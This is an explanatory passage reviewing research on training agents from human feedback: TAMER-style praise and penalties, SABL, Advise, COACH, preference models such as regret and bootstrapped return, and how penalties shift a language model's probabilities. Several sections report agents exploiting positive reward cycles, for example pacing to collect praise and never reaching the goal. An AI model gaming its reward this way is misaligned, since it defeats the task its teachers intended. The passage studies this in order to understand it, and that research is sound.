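Knox and Stone suspected that low values worked better because people give so much praise. They compared the total praise and total penalties from 46 people who had trained TAMER agents to play Tetris or drive a simulated car up a hill. Forty-five gave more praise than penalties, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris agents could not clear even ten lines per game, yet their teachers gave mostly praise.

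### A maze with one exit

The maze had 30 cells, and the shortest route to the goal took 19 steps. Participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk taught a simulated robot to find water as fast as possible, using one key for reward and one for punishment. The keys were worth +1 and −1, but participants knew only that pressing faster made the feedback stronger. Each participant trained an agent with one of five values of γ until the agent had reached the goal five times or taken 300 steps.

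Agents performed worse as γ rose. The significance tests that Knox and Stone report are consistent with these counts of agents that reached the goal all five times: 10 of 10 at γ = 0, 7 of 8 at 0.7, 5 of 10 at 0.9 and 1 of 7 at 1. The groups are small, and the difference between 0 and 0.7 could easily be due to chance, but a difference as large as the one between 0 and 1 would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.0006).

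In each group, the agents that never reached the goal were those whose ratio of praise to penalties was above a certain cut-off, and this cut-off fell as γ rose. At γ = 0, every teacher gave more praise than penalties. At 0.99 and 1, most teachers gave more penalties than praise, including the teachers of the few successful agents. One teacher in the 0.9 group said that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that "Only [the punishment] key stroke worked."

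Teachers therefore seem to have adapted somewhat, whereas the teachers in Ho and colleagues' dog experiments kept rewarding the early steps even when a learner exploited this. But the two studies measured different things, and a teacher can keep praising correct steps while lowering the overall ratio by penalising the agent for turning back.

Knox and Stone found at least one positive reward cycle in the learned rewards of 35 of the 42 trained agents, or 83.3%. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, an earlier report of the experiment, gives the same count, but a preview in the later article gives 86.6%, and *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* gives 66.7%. The 66.7% may be a mix-up, since it is also the share of teachers who gave more praise than penalties. Half of the teachers who gave mostly penalties still created a cycle.

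Each teacher in the maze worked with only one value of γ, so both the rewards and the planning differed between groups. Knox and Stone also ran a test with fixed rewards. They took the reward functions learned from 19 teachers of the hill-climbing car and trained new agents on each one at many values of γ. At γ = 1 all 19 agents ended with the worst possible performance, and at 0.99 all but one did. Every agent collected more predicted reward per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. The weakness of this test is that the teachers had trained myopic agents and might have given different feedback to an agent that planned. The maze experiment doesn't have that weakness, and its results support the same conclusion.

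### Sending the agent back to the start

Because an agent stops receiving praise once it reaches the goal, Knox and Stone tried a continuing version of the maze, in which the agent returns to the start after stepping into the goal and can keep collecting reward. The same change would fix the problem in the corridor by making repeated trips to the goal worth more than pacing, unless the teacher praised steps in both directions equally.

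With 20 to 23 teachers per group, 14 of 20 agents reached the goal five times at γ = 0.9, 19 of 23 at 0.99 and 12 of 23 at 1. Results did not differ significantly among the values of γ below 1. The link between praise and failure also disappeared. At γ = 0.9 and below, agents that received proportionally more praise did better, as one would expect.

Since agents with low and high γ did about equally well, Knox and Stone looked for other benefits of planning ahead. Using only the agents that had learned the task, they placed an obstacle on the shortest route. At γ = 0.99, 9 of 19 agents found another way to the goal. One of 14 did so at 0.9, one of 12 at 1, and none at lower values. In another test, the agents started from ten cells off the usual route, and 18 of the 19 at γ = 0.99 reached the goal from all ten. These agents had apparently learned something about where the goal was, as well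 as which way to turn in each cell. However, agents with different values of γ may have explored different parts of the maze during training, which could explain some of the difference.

VI-TAMER can update every cell because the maze is tiny. In larger tasks, most algorithms concentrate on states near the agent's current position. Knox and Stone tested this kind of local bias with an agent that planned by simulating 40-step paths from its current position. Even in the continuing maze at γ = 0.99, this agent took a median of 250 steps to reach the goal for the first time, compared with 70 for VI-TAMER. All values started at zero, so praise made familiar cells look better than cells the agent had never considered, and the agent stayed near the familiar ones. Step penalties have the opposite effect. Starting with high estimates for unexplored cells might help, but the agent would then explore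 for a long time while ignoring its teacher's feedback.

The hill-climbing car task, where the learning algorithm was also locally biased, showed a similar limit. Converting it to a continuing task improved performance at every γ from 0.3 upwards, but performance was best at γ = 0.7 and still especially poor above 0.9.

In a last experiment, Knox and Stone added a pit that was closer to the start than the goal was. A teacher who gave only penalties could succeed in the original maze, but here would teach an episodic agent to jump into the pit. VI-TAMER in the continuing version again performed best. In the episodic version, the locally biased agent was significantly more likely than VI-TAMER to reach the goal ten times. Knox and Stone suspect that its poor planning made it worse at finding positive reward cycles, which partly protected it from a badly chosen objective.

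Knox and Stone recommend that agents learning from human reward either act myopically or treat the task as continuing. For practical systems, they recommend the myopic option until someone solves the problem of local bias. Their evidence comes from one maze, one driving task and one way of giving feedback, and they acknowledge that other instructions, keys or tasks might give different results.

### When the teacher says nothing

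When a teacher does not press a key, TAMER and VI-TAMER can skip that step or count it as a reward of zero, but neither choice accounts for why the teacher was silent. In *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (2014), Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues sorted teachers by when they gave explicit feedback.

| Teacher's strategy | After correct actions | After wrong actions | Count |
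|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-focused | Usually praises | Usually silent | 125 |
| Balanced | Usually praises | Usually penalises | 93 |
| Punishment-focused | Usually silent | Usually penalises | 6 |
| Inactive | Usually silent | Usually silent | 3 |

The counts add up to 227, but only 169 people took part in the two user studies, so the counts probably refer to training sessions. In more than half of the 227, silence usually followed a wrong action.

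Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning (SABL) models these habits with probabilities. It assumes a teacher misjudges an action with probability ε, and stays silent with probability μ⁺ after an action she considers correct and μ⁻ after one she considers wrong.

| Feedback | Probability if the action was correct | Probability if it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | (1 − ε)(1 − μ⁺) | ε(1 − μ⁺) |
| Penalty | ε(1 − μ⁻) | (1 − ε)(1 − μ⁻) |
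| Silence | (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻ | εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻ |

Like Ho and colleagues' action-signalling learner, SABL multiplies these probabilities together for each candidate policy and selects the policy with the highest product. At ε = 0.2, praise multiplies the odds that the action was correct by four, whatever the teacher's strategy. The effect of silence depends on the strategy. If μ⁺ is 0.1 and μ⁻ is 0.9, as for a reward-focused teacher, silence has a probability of 0.26 after a correct action and 0.74 after a wrong one. Swapping the two values reverses this. If they are equal, silence carries no information, which is how the action-signalling learner treats it.

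SABL requires the designer to supply μ⁺ and μ⁻, but an extended version, I-SABL, infers them. Once explicit feedback has shown which action is right in a situation, I-SABL can use it to determine whether the teacher's earlier silences there followed right or wrong actions.

In the user studies, people taught a virtual dog to run towards rats that approached a cornfield from 12 points. In the first study, the dog learned the task perfectly in 53% of sessions with SABL, compared with 17% for a learner that resembled TAMER and ignored silence, and 19% for one that counted silence as zero reward. In the second study, which recruited only from dog-training forums, I-SABL succeeded in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23%. SABL's success rate differed so much between the two studies that their results should not be pooled.

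These experiments don't test whether SABL avoids positive reward cycles. The dog's choice did not affect where the next rat appeared, so no learner could return to a state to collect more praise. SABL's gains came from better handling of silence and mistakes.

Loftin and colleagues tested longer tasks only with simulated teachers, in a grid with 192 possible target policies. When the teacher was reward-focused, I-SABL identified the right policy after an average of 69 steps. SABL took 65 steps if it assumed the correct teacher strategy and 153 if it assumed a balanced teacher. If it assumed a punishment-focused teacher, it failed in most runs because it treated silence after mistakes as approval.

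I-SABL also needed far less feedback from a teacher who gave mainly penalties, about 15 explicit signals compared with 54 from the reward-focused teacher. As the agent improved, the penalty-focused teacher had less to penalise, and I-SABL counted silence as agreement. The simulated teachers followed the formula the learner assumed, and real teachers may be less consistent. Still, the result shows that penalties can be an efficient way to teach if the learner doesn't treat them as reward to maximise.

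### Counting votes

Advise, an algorithm that Griffith and colleagues introduced in 2013 under the name policy shaping, counts praise as a vote for an action and a penalty as a vote against it. If Δ is the number of votes for an action in a given state minus the number against, the probability that the action is good is

P(good) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ),

where C is the assumed probability that any one vote is correct. At C = 0.7, an action with one net vote has a probability of 0.70, and one with three has a probability of 0.93. The formula treats votes as independent, although a teacher who misjudges an action once will probably do so again.

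In Advise, the agent learns from both the teacher's feedback and an ordinary programmed reward, such as a game score. It derives a probability for each action from each source, multiplies the two sets of probabilities, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Praise can change which actions the agent tries without being added to the return.

Griffith's team tested Advise with a simulated teacher. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues tested it with 26 volunteers. The volunteers watched recorded games of Pac-Man and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. Everyone judged the same moves, so differences in the results could not come from teachers seeing different games. Agents then used the votes while learning to play Pac-Man over the course of 1,000 games.

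| Source of votes | Average score, first board | Average score, second board |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People, no instruction about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means "good" | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means "bad" | 459 | 410 |

People outperformed the simulated teacher, which knew only one winning strategy and penalised moves that belonged to other winning strategies. The reported confidence intervals make these differences look more certain than they are, because they were calculated as if the 30 learning runs with each person's votes were separate samples, although there were only 26 people.

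The volunteers were silent about 30% of the time. Agents did better when they took that silence as approval, even when Cederborg and colleagues had told the volunteers that silence would mean "bad". But the recorded moves were better than random, and an agent that counted them all as good did better than one that counted them all as bad, so the result may not show that people naturally use silence to approve. The effect of the instructions is also hard to isolate, because every volunteer first judged the games without them.

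Loftin and colleagues found that silence more often followed mistakes, while the Pac-Man agents did best by treating it as approval. Both can be true because the finding by Loftin and colleagues concerns teachers' habits, while the Pac-Man result also depends on how good the agents' actions were to begin with. A fixed rule for interpreting silence is therefore unlikely to work for every teacher and every stage of learning.

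### Comments on current behaviour

SABL and Advise assume that a correct action gets the same kind of feedback whenever the agent takes it. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this assumption with another virtual dog, which had to reach a goal quickly without crossing a forbidden area.

Participants first watched the dog complete the task twice. Depending on the group, it went straight through the forbidden area ("bad"), took a safe but long route ("alright") or the shortest safe route ("good"). On the third attempt, the dog took the long route in every group. Participants rated each step on a scale from −50 to 50, and the test compared the groups' ratings of the first step of the third attempt.

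| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean rating of the same step | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

Participants praised the same step when it was an improvement and penalized it when it was not. This fits Sarin and Cushman's later finding that ratings depend on a learner's previous choices. The praise in the "bad" group was only just significant in a one-sided test, and MacGlashan and colleagues do not report how many people took part.

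They propose that feedback resembles the advantage function,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where Q(s, a) is the average return from taking action a in state s and then following the current policy, and V(s) is the value of the state under that policy. An action's advantage is positive if it is better than what the agent usually does. It shrinks to zero as the agent adopts the action, so praise should fade once the lesson is learned.

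The ratings support only part of this. The group whose dog had always taken the long route gave the lowest mean rating, even though the dog was doing what it usually did and its step therefore had an advantage of about zero. The "good" group should have rated more harshly, because its dog had got worse, but the two groups did not differ significantly. Participants seem to have compared the dog with the best route as well as with its own past behaviour.

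Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans (COACH) uses feedback of this kind to adjust the policy directly. After feedback f on action a in state s, it changes the policy's parameters θ by

Δθ = αf ∇ log π(a | s).

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, α is the step size, and ∇ gives the direction that increases the logarithm most steeply. Praise makes the action more likely, a penalty makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. If the feedback equals the advantage, COACH converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. A teacher can only estimate the advantage, because she sees the agent's actions but not its probabilities.

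MacGlashan and colleagues tested COACH on a wheeled robot that had a camera and chose an action every 33 milliseconds. The robot learned five behaviours, including following a ball and backing away from it, each in under two minutes. With TAMER, it learned the three simpler behaviours but failed at the two that combined earlier lessons.

Praise could also make TAMER unlearn a behaviour. The trainer first gave many quick rewards when the robot stayed still near a ball, so TAMER learned to predict a high reward for staying. A later single reward was lower than this prediction and pulled it below the prediction for moving forward, so the robot drove off. With COACH, any positive feedback for staying would have made staying more likely. The setup also favoured COACH, because the only trainer was on the research team and used teaching methods that COACH was designed to support.

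### One record under each rule

Suppose a teacher is training a delivery robot that used to drive through a puddle. It now chooses between waiting in front of the puddle and going round it. The teacher praises the robot the first two times it waits and says nothing the third time. When it goes round, she praises it. The next time it waits, she scolds it, because she has seen that it can do better.

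The robot has received +1, +1, silence and −1 for waiting, and +1 for going round. For VI-TAMER, suppose that waiting leaves the robot where it is, while going round completes the delivery and ends the episode.

| Rule | Waiting | Going round | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER, average reward with silence as 0 | 0.25 | 1 | Goes round |
| VI-TAMER, value at γ = 0.9 | 2.5 | 1 | Waits for ever |
| Advise, C = 0.7, ignoring silence | 0.70 | 0.70 | Tie |
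| SABL, reward-focused teacher | 26% | 74% | Goes round |
| SABL, punishment-focused teacher | 74% | 26% | Waits |
| COACH, starting from even odds, α = 1 | 43% | 57% | Usually goes round |

TAMER compares average rewards, and the scolding and silence have lowered the average for waiting. VI-TAMER uses the same averages but multiplies the small reward for waiting by ten, because the robot can collect it at every step. Advise counts one net vote for each action, so it has to use its programmed reward to choose between them.

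For SABL, the four explicit signals cancel out exactly, so the result depends entirely on the one silence. With ε at 0.2, going round is the more likely target if the teacher tends to be silent after mistakes, and waiting is more likely if she tends to be silent after correct actions.

COACH is the only rule in the table whose result depends on the order of the feedback. After two rounds of praise, the robot usually waits, so praise for the rarer action has a larger effect. The same five signals in reverse order would leave the robot waiting 59% of the time. This sensitivity to order suits a teacher whose standards rise as the robot improves, but a careless last comment can undo earlier lessons. The full TAMER system also gives recent feedback more weight, though the simple average does not.

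### What each rule gives up

TAMER avoids positive reward cycles but needs constant supervision, and it has no knowledge of the goal to fall back on when something blocks the usual route. Planning agents can sometimes find another route, but they can get trapped in positive reward cycles.

Advise has the same limitation as TAMER, since a vote for turning left at one corner contains no information about where the route leads. It can overcome this limitation only because a programmed reward supplies the goal. SABL can learn a goal from the teacher alone if the designer lists the possible goals in advance, as Loftin and colleagues did in their grid. Without such a list, the number of possible policies grows exponentially with the number of states.

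COACH stores only a policy, so it too cannot plan when the environment changes. Its feedback also goes out of date as the robot learns. Praise for waiting was correct when the robot would otherwise have entered the puddle, but it would mislead a later version that already knew how to go round. A designer therefore cannot safely reuse COACH's saved feedback to train a new agent.

These systems date from 2009 to 2017, and researchers tested them on mazes, simple games and small robots. Ratings of single actions remain useful when a teacher, like a sports coach, can recognise good performance but cannot demonstrate it. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) lists such ratings as one of five kinds of guidance, alongside preferences between two behaviours.

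Preferences have since become the dominant form of feedback. Metz, Lindner and colleagues reviewed 141 papers in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024). In a 2025 version, they note that many people now use "RLHF" to mean learning from comparisons alone. They consider this too narrow and argue for combining several kinds of feedback. Their framework also records the state of the person, the interface and the agent at the time of feedback, so a learner could account for a tired teacher or a recently improved agent.

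Comparisons avoid some of the problems with single ratings. A teacher who picks the better of two clips does not have to decide what counts as zero, and a habit of praising everything does not affect her choice. But if the clips are equally long, adding the same constant to the reward for every step does not change which clip has the higher total. The comparisons therefore cannot determine the reward's zero point, and an agent that uses the learned reward in a task that can end may still stop too early or never finish.

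## Experiments on choices: inferring a reward from what people prefer

Comparisons leave the zero point open because of the formula that turns them into rewards. Most systems use the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers option A to option B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

If answers A and B have equal rewards, the chance that a person prefers A is 50%. If A's reward is higher by 1, the chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, the chance is 88%. A learning program uses such percentages to infer the differences in reward. Suppose people prefer A to B 73% of the time, and B to C 73% of the time. A's reward is then 1 higher than B's, and B's is 1 higher than C's, so the model predicts that people will prefer A to C 88% of the time. A designer can check this prediction.

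Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 fit these choices as well as 102, 101 and 100 do, because the formula uses only the differences between rewards. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't affect an agent that just picks the best answer, but it does matter if the designer applies a curve such as a square root to the rewards. The size of each difference is inferred entirely from how inconsistently people choose. If everyone always preferred A to B, we could infer which reward is higher but not by how much.

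### What people compare in a clip

When people compare clips of behaviour instead of single answers, the designer must choose what replaces r_A. The usual choice is partial return, the sum of the rewards within the clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people judge clips by something other than partial return.

Suppose an agent is five steps from a goal and each step costs 1. In one clip it walks two steps towards the goal, and in another it walks two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the model predicts an even split, although nearly everyone would prefer the first. Knox and colleagues propose regret, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best available behaviour. If nothing happens by chance,

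regret = V*(start) − (partial return + V*(end)),

where V* is the value of a state under the best policy. The starting state is worth −5. Walking towards the goal ends in a state worth −3, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. Walking away ends in a state worth −7, and the regret is 4. With regret in the logistic formula, lower being better, the predicted chance of preferring the first clip is 98%.

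When outcomes depend partly on chance, regret measures the quality of the decision, regardless of luck. A clip of someone winning the lottery has a high partial return, but its regret is also high if buying the ticket was a mistake.

Regret also removes the problem of the unknown constant. If every step in the example gave a reward of 1 instead of -1, partial return would predict the same choices, but regret would predict different ones, because walking towards the goal would now be a mistake. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited choices made according to regret determine a reward with the same optimal policies as the original. They show that partial return has no such guarantee in tasks of variable length, or when people choose perfectly consistently. It also has none for clips of a single step, which contain no information about the discount factor. These theorems assume that people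 follow the rule in question and do not establish whether they do.

### Vans, coins and sheep

Knox and colleagues tested this with a delivery van on a grid of 100 cells. Reaching the destination gave a reward of +50, hitting a sheep gave −50, and either one ended the episode. Each move gave −1 on ordinary road and −2 on brick, a roadblock subtracted 1 more, and a coin added 1. Participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk learned these values as dollar amounts and drove the van themselves. They then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After the researchers removed people who had misunderstood the task, 1,812 choices from 50 participants remained.

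They scored each model by its average loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the choices people made. The last column shows this loss as a typical probability (a geometric mean).

| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the choice made |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The regret model fits better, but neither model predicts individual choices well, partly because participants could answer "same" and no model can do better than chance on those answers. A separate test supports the main claim more directly. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the clip that left the van in a better position, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3.

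Knox and colleagues then learned rewards from the choices and computed the best policy for each reward. With about 180 choices or more, both models always produced nearly optimal driving. With between 18 and 90, the regret model did so more often. The choices included a second batch that they had collected solely to improve the partial return model's results. Without that batch, the partial return model led to worse driving than moving at random.

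Partial return requires pairs in which one clip ends early, so a designer who wants to use it in a task that can end should include such pairs deliberately. If one clip reaches the goal after one step and the other continues for three, a constant added to each step's reward counts once in the first and three times in the second, so it no longer cancels.

Regret is also harder to compute than partial return, which needs only addition. To calculate regret, the program has to find the best available behaviour for every reward it considers. Knox and colleagues approximated this using policies they had prepared in advance. Using regret also means assuming that people can recognise good behaviour, which they are less likely to do in a field they don't know.

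### Beliefs about what comes next

A person may prefer a clip because they mistakenly think the agent ends up well placed. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a robot looking for treasure on a grid. Someone who believes that the grid wraps round, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, might prefer a clip in which the robot heads for the left edge. If the grid doesn't wrap round, a program that uses regret and the correct map will infer that the person finds the left edge itself rewarding.

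Their alternative is the bootstrapped return,

r(s₀, a₀) + … + r(s_T−1, a_T−1) + V(s_T),

which is the partial return plus V, the person's own estimate of what will follow the last state. The program learns r and V together and does not assume that V is accurate. In the treasure example, V would be high at the left edge and r would not.

Their alignment theorem assumes two axioms. The first is that some reward function ranks endless futures, including uncertain ones, as the person does. The second is that she prefers one clip to another exactly when she prefers the future she imagines following it. In that imagined future, the clip must not affect how often each state occurs in the long run. The theorem then guarantees that some pair of r and V fits all her preferences between clips, and that r in any such pair also ranks endless futures as she does. The agent can discard V, which contains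 her mistaken beliefs, and plan with r and a correct map.

The first axiom excludes many of the goals discussed earlier because it assumes that the person ranks uncertain futures by their average return. The theorem therefore doesn't cover someone who is cautious about her total return or wants to protect the worse-served of two wards. The theorem also applies only to futures that never end, where adding a constant to the reward is harmless.

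Marklund and Van Roy also work out what happens if the program has unlimited data but assumes the wrong rule. The table shows whether the learned reward matches the person's goals.

| What the person compares | Program assumes partial return | Program assumes regret | Program assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Regret | If her beliefs are correct | If her beliefs are correct | If her beliefs are correct |
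| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

Bootstrapped return is the safest assumption because it includes partial return as the special case where V is zero everywhere. However, this flexibility requires more data. In a simulation with 25 cells and short clips, the program needed about 15,000 choices (600 per cell) to bring its typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is more than eight times as many choices as Knox and colleagues collected. Learning was faster when both clips ended in the same cell, because V then cancels. The program also recovered the same reward from two simulated people who had the same goal, even though one of them believed that the grid wrapped round. No real people took part, and the van experiment doesn't test this result in people because Knox and colleagues had taught their participants how the grid worked.

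### Changing the people instead of the model

If people don't choose as an algorithm assumes, a designer could also change how they choose. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with the same delivery task. Some participants saw each clip's partial return or regret. Others learned to calculate one of the two, practised with feedback, and then compared clips either in the same task or in a new one about a spaceship. The rest had no training in either rule, but instead of "Which path do you prefer?" they were asked either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" (for partial return) or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" (for regret).

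The table shows the share of choices each rule predicted correctly, first for the control group and then for the group the researchers had steered towards that rule.

| Change | People per group | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values on screen | 39–43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training, same task | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, new task | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
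| New question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Steering people towards partial return worked every time, but steering them towards regret worked only when they saw the values or stayed in the task they had trained on. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning regret and then a second task tired people out, but those participants rated the difficulty of focusing at only 2.4 out of 7. Regret also already predicted 73% of the control group's choices, which left less room for improvement. The question about decision-making also failed to steer people towards regret in a version of the task with random tunnels, where regret's accuracy was 61.2%, against 65.9% in the control group.

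All these figures except those in the first row come from groups of nine or ten people. The significance tests treat each choice as a separate sample, although a single person made as many as 50, so the results are less certain than the reported p-values imply.

Better conformity usually led to better learned rewards. According to the paper's conclusion, all the training improved the rewards, but its summary of results marks one exception. Participants who had trained on partial return in the same task followed it closely, yet the rewards learned from their choices performed poorly. The unknown constant is probably the cause again, because these clips were random and few pairs included one that ended early. Results improved when the researchers added 50 artificial comparisons that included such a clip.

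This training can correct people or reshape them, depending on the rule. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues intend to change only how people express their values. In a survey afterwards, trainees rated how often they had agreed with the rule they were taught, from 1 (never) to 7 (always). The average was 6.3 for regret and 4.2 for partial return. Training in regret seems to have helped people apply a standard they already held. Training in partial return got them to apply one they often disagreed with, which is closer to teaching them to answer in the form the algorithm expects. That can be legitimate, because someone who honestly answers a question about immediate outcomes hasn't changed her mind. But it does harm if the program then treats her answer as her overall preference.

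The instructions told participants what a sheep or a coin was worth, so the researchers could check the learned reward against a known answer. Because participants were given these values, the experiments can't show whether people's own values stayed the same. When people compare essays or medical advice, no known answer exists, and a new question might change their judgement without anyone noticing.

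### A refused gamble, misread

A ranking of outcomes doesn't give an agent enough information to decide which risks to take. Knox and colleagues describe a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a risky one that loses 10 half the time and wins the other half. Whether the win is worth 9 or 11, a perfectly consistent person who only compares outcomes will rank the win above the safe outcome and the safe outcome above the loss. But on average the risky action is worse than the safe one if the win is worth 9, and better if it is worth 11. To tell these cases apart, a program needs data on choices between gambles, and those choices also depend on the person's attitude to risk.

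Suppose someone takes a sure 5 over an even chance of 11 or 0. A program that assumes she is risk-neutral, meaning that she maximises the average, starts by fixing the value of 5 at 5 and the value of 0 at 0. Her choice then implies

½ × r(11) + ½ × 0 < 5, so r(11) < 10.

Later, the program has to choose for her between two certain payments of 5 and one certain payment of 11. It values the two payments at 10 and the single one at less than 10, so it takes the two, which leaves her 1 worse off even though neither option involved risk.

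More data of the same kind makes the program's estimate more precise but does not reduce its error. If she has the exponential utility from earlier, with α = 0.1, she will take the gamble over a sure 5 once the chance of winning 11 exceeds 59%. A risk-neutral program will calculate from this threshold that 11 is worth 5/0.59, or about 8.5. It will still rank single payments correctly, since a larger one always gets a higher value. The mistake only appears when it adds payments up, because it treats her caution about risk as a sign that she values larger payments at less than their full amount.

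### What biased behaviour reveals

A program that knew how she felt about risk could avoid this mistake, and in some cases could learn more from her than from a perfectly rational person. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) studied this with simulated people who acted in small random environments instead of answering questions. Each person had one of 64 possible rewards and one bias, such as random noise, short-sightedness, optimism, pessimism, an illusion of control over chance events, or loss aversion. The program knew the type and strength of the person's bias, and inferred the reward from up to 30 steps of behaviour.

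With 30 steps, the program learned more from biased behaviour than from rational behaviour for at least one strength of every type of bias except loss aversion. This is because a rational person often acts the same way under very different rewards. In a small grid, for example, the rational person always walked round a hole to reach a reward of 4, whether a smaller reward nearby was worth 1 or nothing. A short-sighted person went for the smaller reward when it was worth 1, which revealed that she valued it.

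The effect was larger in a driving simulation with four possible rewards. A driver who planned three steps ahead revealed about half the information needed to identify the reward, and one who planned seven steps ahead revealed almost none. The same principle explains why the Bradley-Terry model can measure how far apart two rewards are only when people's choices are somewhat inconsistent.

Loss aversion may be the exception because of how the researchers modelled it. They applied a curve to the reward at each step, but the person still maximised the average total. She behaved exactly like a rational person with different rewards, so her bias gave the program no new kind of evidence. Being cautious about the total reward is different, so the result doesn't show that risk-averse people are uninformative.

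The findings reverse when the program has the wrong model of the person. Chan and colleagues had it treat every simulated person as rational apart from random noise, which is the Bradley-Terry assumption extended to actions. Its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. If a short-sighted person walks to a small reward because she hasn't looked far enough ahead to see a larger one, the program will infer that the larger one isn't much better.

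An approximate model of a person's bias often helped. The program usually did much better when it assumed the right type of bias at the wrong strength than when it assumed random noise. Mistaking one form of short-sightedness for another also worked better than assuming random noise. But every simulated person had a single bias, and real people have several at once, some of them unknown. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task. As with training people to follow partial return, the resulting behaviour would be useful only to a program that knew about the training.

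### Telling values from caution

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from a person's behaviour, and a risk-sensitive version also infers their attitude to risk. Chan and colleagues cite an early example by Singh, Lacotte, Majumdar and Pavone, *Risk-sensitive inverse reinforcement learning via semi- and non-parametric methods* (2017). The simulations by Tung and colleagues described earlier support this approach.

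A single choice fits many explanations. The person who refused the gamble might have an exponential or square-root utility, or she might consider only the worst half of outcomes. She might be a pessimist, who in Chan and colleagues' model shifts probability towards bad outcomes in proportion to exp(ω × value), with ω below zero. At ω = −0.1, she treats an even chance of 11 as a chance of about 25%, so the gamble is worth 2.75 to her. Or she might be risk-neutral but value 11 at only 9. Further questions can rule out some of these explanations.

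| Explanation | 105, or an even chance of 111 or 100? | 5, or an even chance of 1,000 or 0? | One 11, or two 5s? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential utility, α = 0.1 | 105 | Gamble | One 11 |
| Square root of the total | Gamble | Gamble | One 11 |
| Worst half of outcomes | 105 | 5 | One 11 |
| Pessimism, ω = −0.1 | 105 | 5 | One 11 |
| Risk-neutral, values 11 at 9 | Depends on her other values | Depends on her other values | Two 5s |

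The last question prevents the earlier mistake, but it involves no chance, so a program that only observes gambles will never ask it. Two explanations still fit the answers to all three questions equally well. To separate them, the program could offer a choice between a sure 1 and the original gamble. The pessimist would reject the sure 1, and the person who considers only the worst half would accept it.

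When people answer inconsistently, the experimenter has to ask more questions. If a person picks her favoured option 75% of the time, about 12 repetitions are enough to identify it with reasonable confidence, but at 60% it takes about 100. Rare dangers need even more data if people learn about them by watching. If a robot's route has a 1% chance of a collision, a teacher has to watch about 300 independent trips to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The designer could state the odds instead, but would then have to allow for people's tendency to give small chances extra weight.

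## Language-model training: what penalties teach

A reward inferred from people's choices affects a language model only through training, which makes some of its answers more likely and others less likely. A negative sample is an answer that training makes less likely because it received a low or negative reward. Unlike a reward for a right answer, a single penalty for a wrong one does not identify which answer is right.

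### Where the probability goes

Suppose a model can give three answers to a question, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. It gets these probabilities by computing a score for each answer, taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Rewarding an answer raises its score by 1 minus its probability and lowers every other answer's score by that other answer's probability. A penalty makes the same changes with the signs reversed.

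Penalising A therefore changes the three scores by −0.4, +0.3 and +0.1. At a step size of 1, the probabilities become about 0.44, 0.44 and 0.12. Most of the probability that A loses goes to B, because B was already more probable than C. The penalty has therefore helped a lot if B is right, but barely at all if C is right.

| Training signal | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
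| Penalty on A | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Penalty on A, then on B | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Penalty on C | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Reward on C | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.31 |

If A and B are both wrong, penalising one and then the other mostly moves probability back and forth between them, and A ends up more likely than it was at the start. Rewarding C once triples its probability, but the model has to produce C before training can reward it, and it does so only one time in ten.

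Over many samples and small steps, penalising wrong answers and rewarding right ones have the same average effect. The model gives the wrong answers A and B 60% and 30% of the time, and the right answer C 10% of the time. Penalising A and B changes the scores of A, B and C by an average of −0.06, −0.03 and +0.09 per sample. Rewarding C gives the same averages, because the probabilities of right and wrong answers add up to 1, so lowering one total raises the other.

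In practice, training uses only a few samples per question, so rewards and penalties can lead to different results. Suppose a question has two correct answers, each with a probability of 0.5. Rewarding whichever one appears first raises its probability to 0.73, which makes it more likely to appear again and earn the next reward. Rewards can therefore eliminate a correct answer by chance, while penalties would leave both probabilities unchanged.

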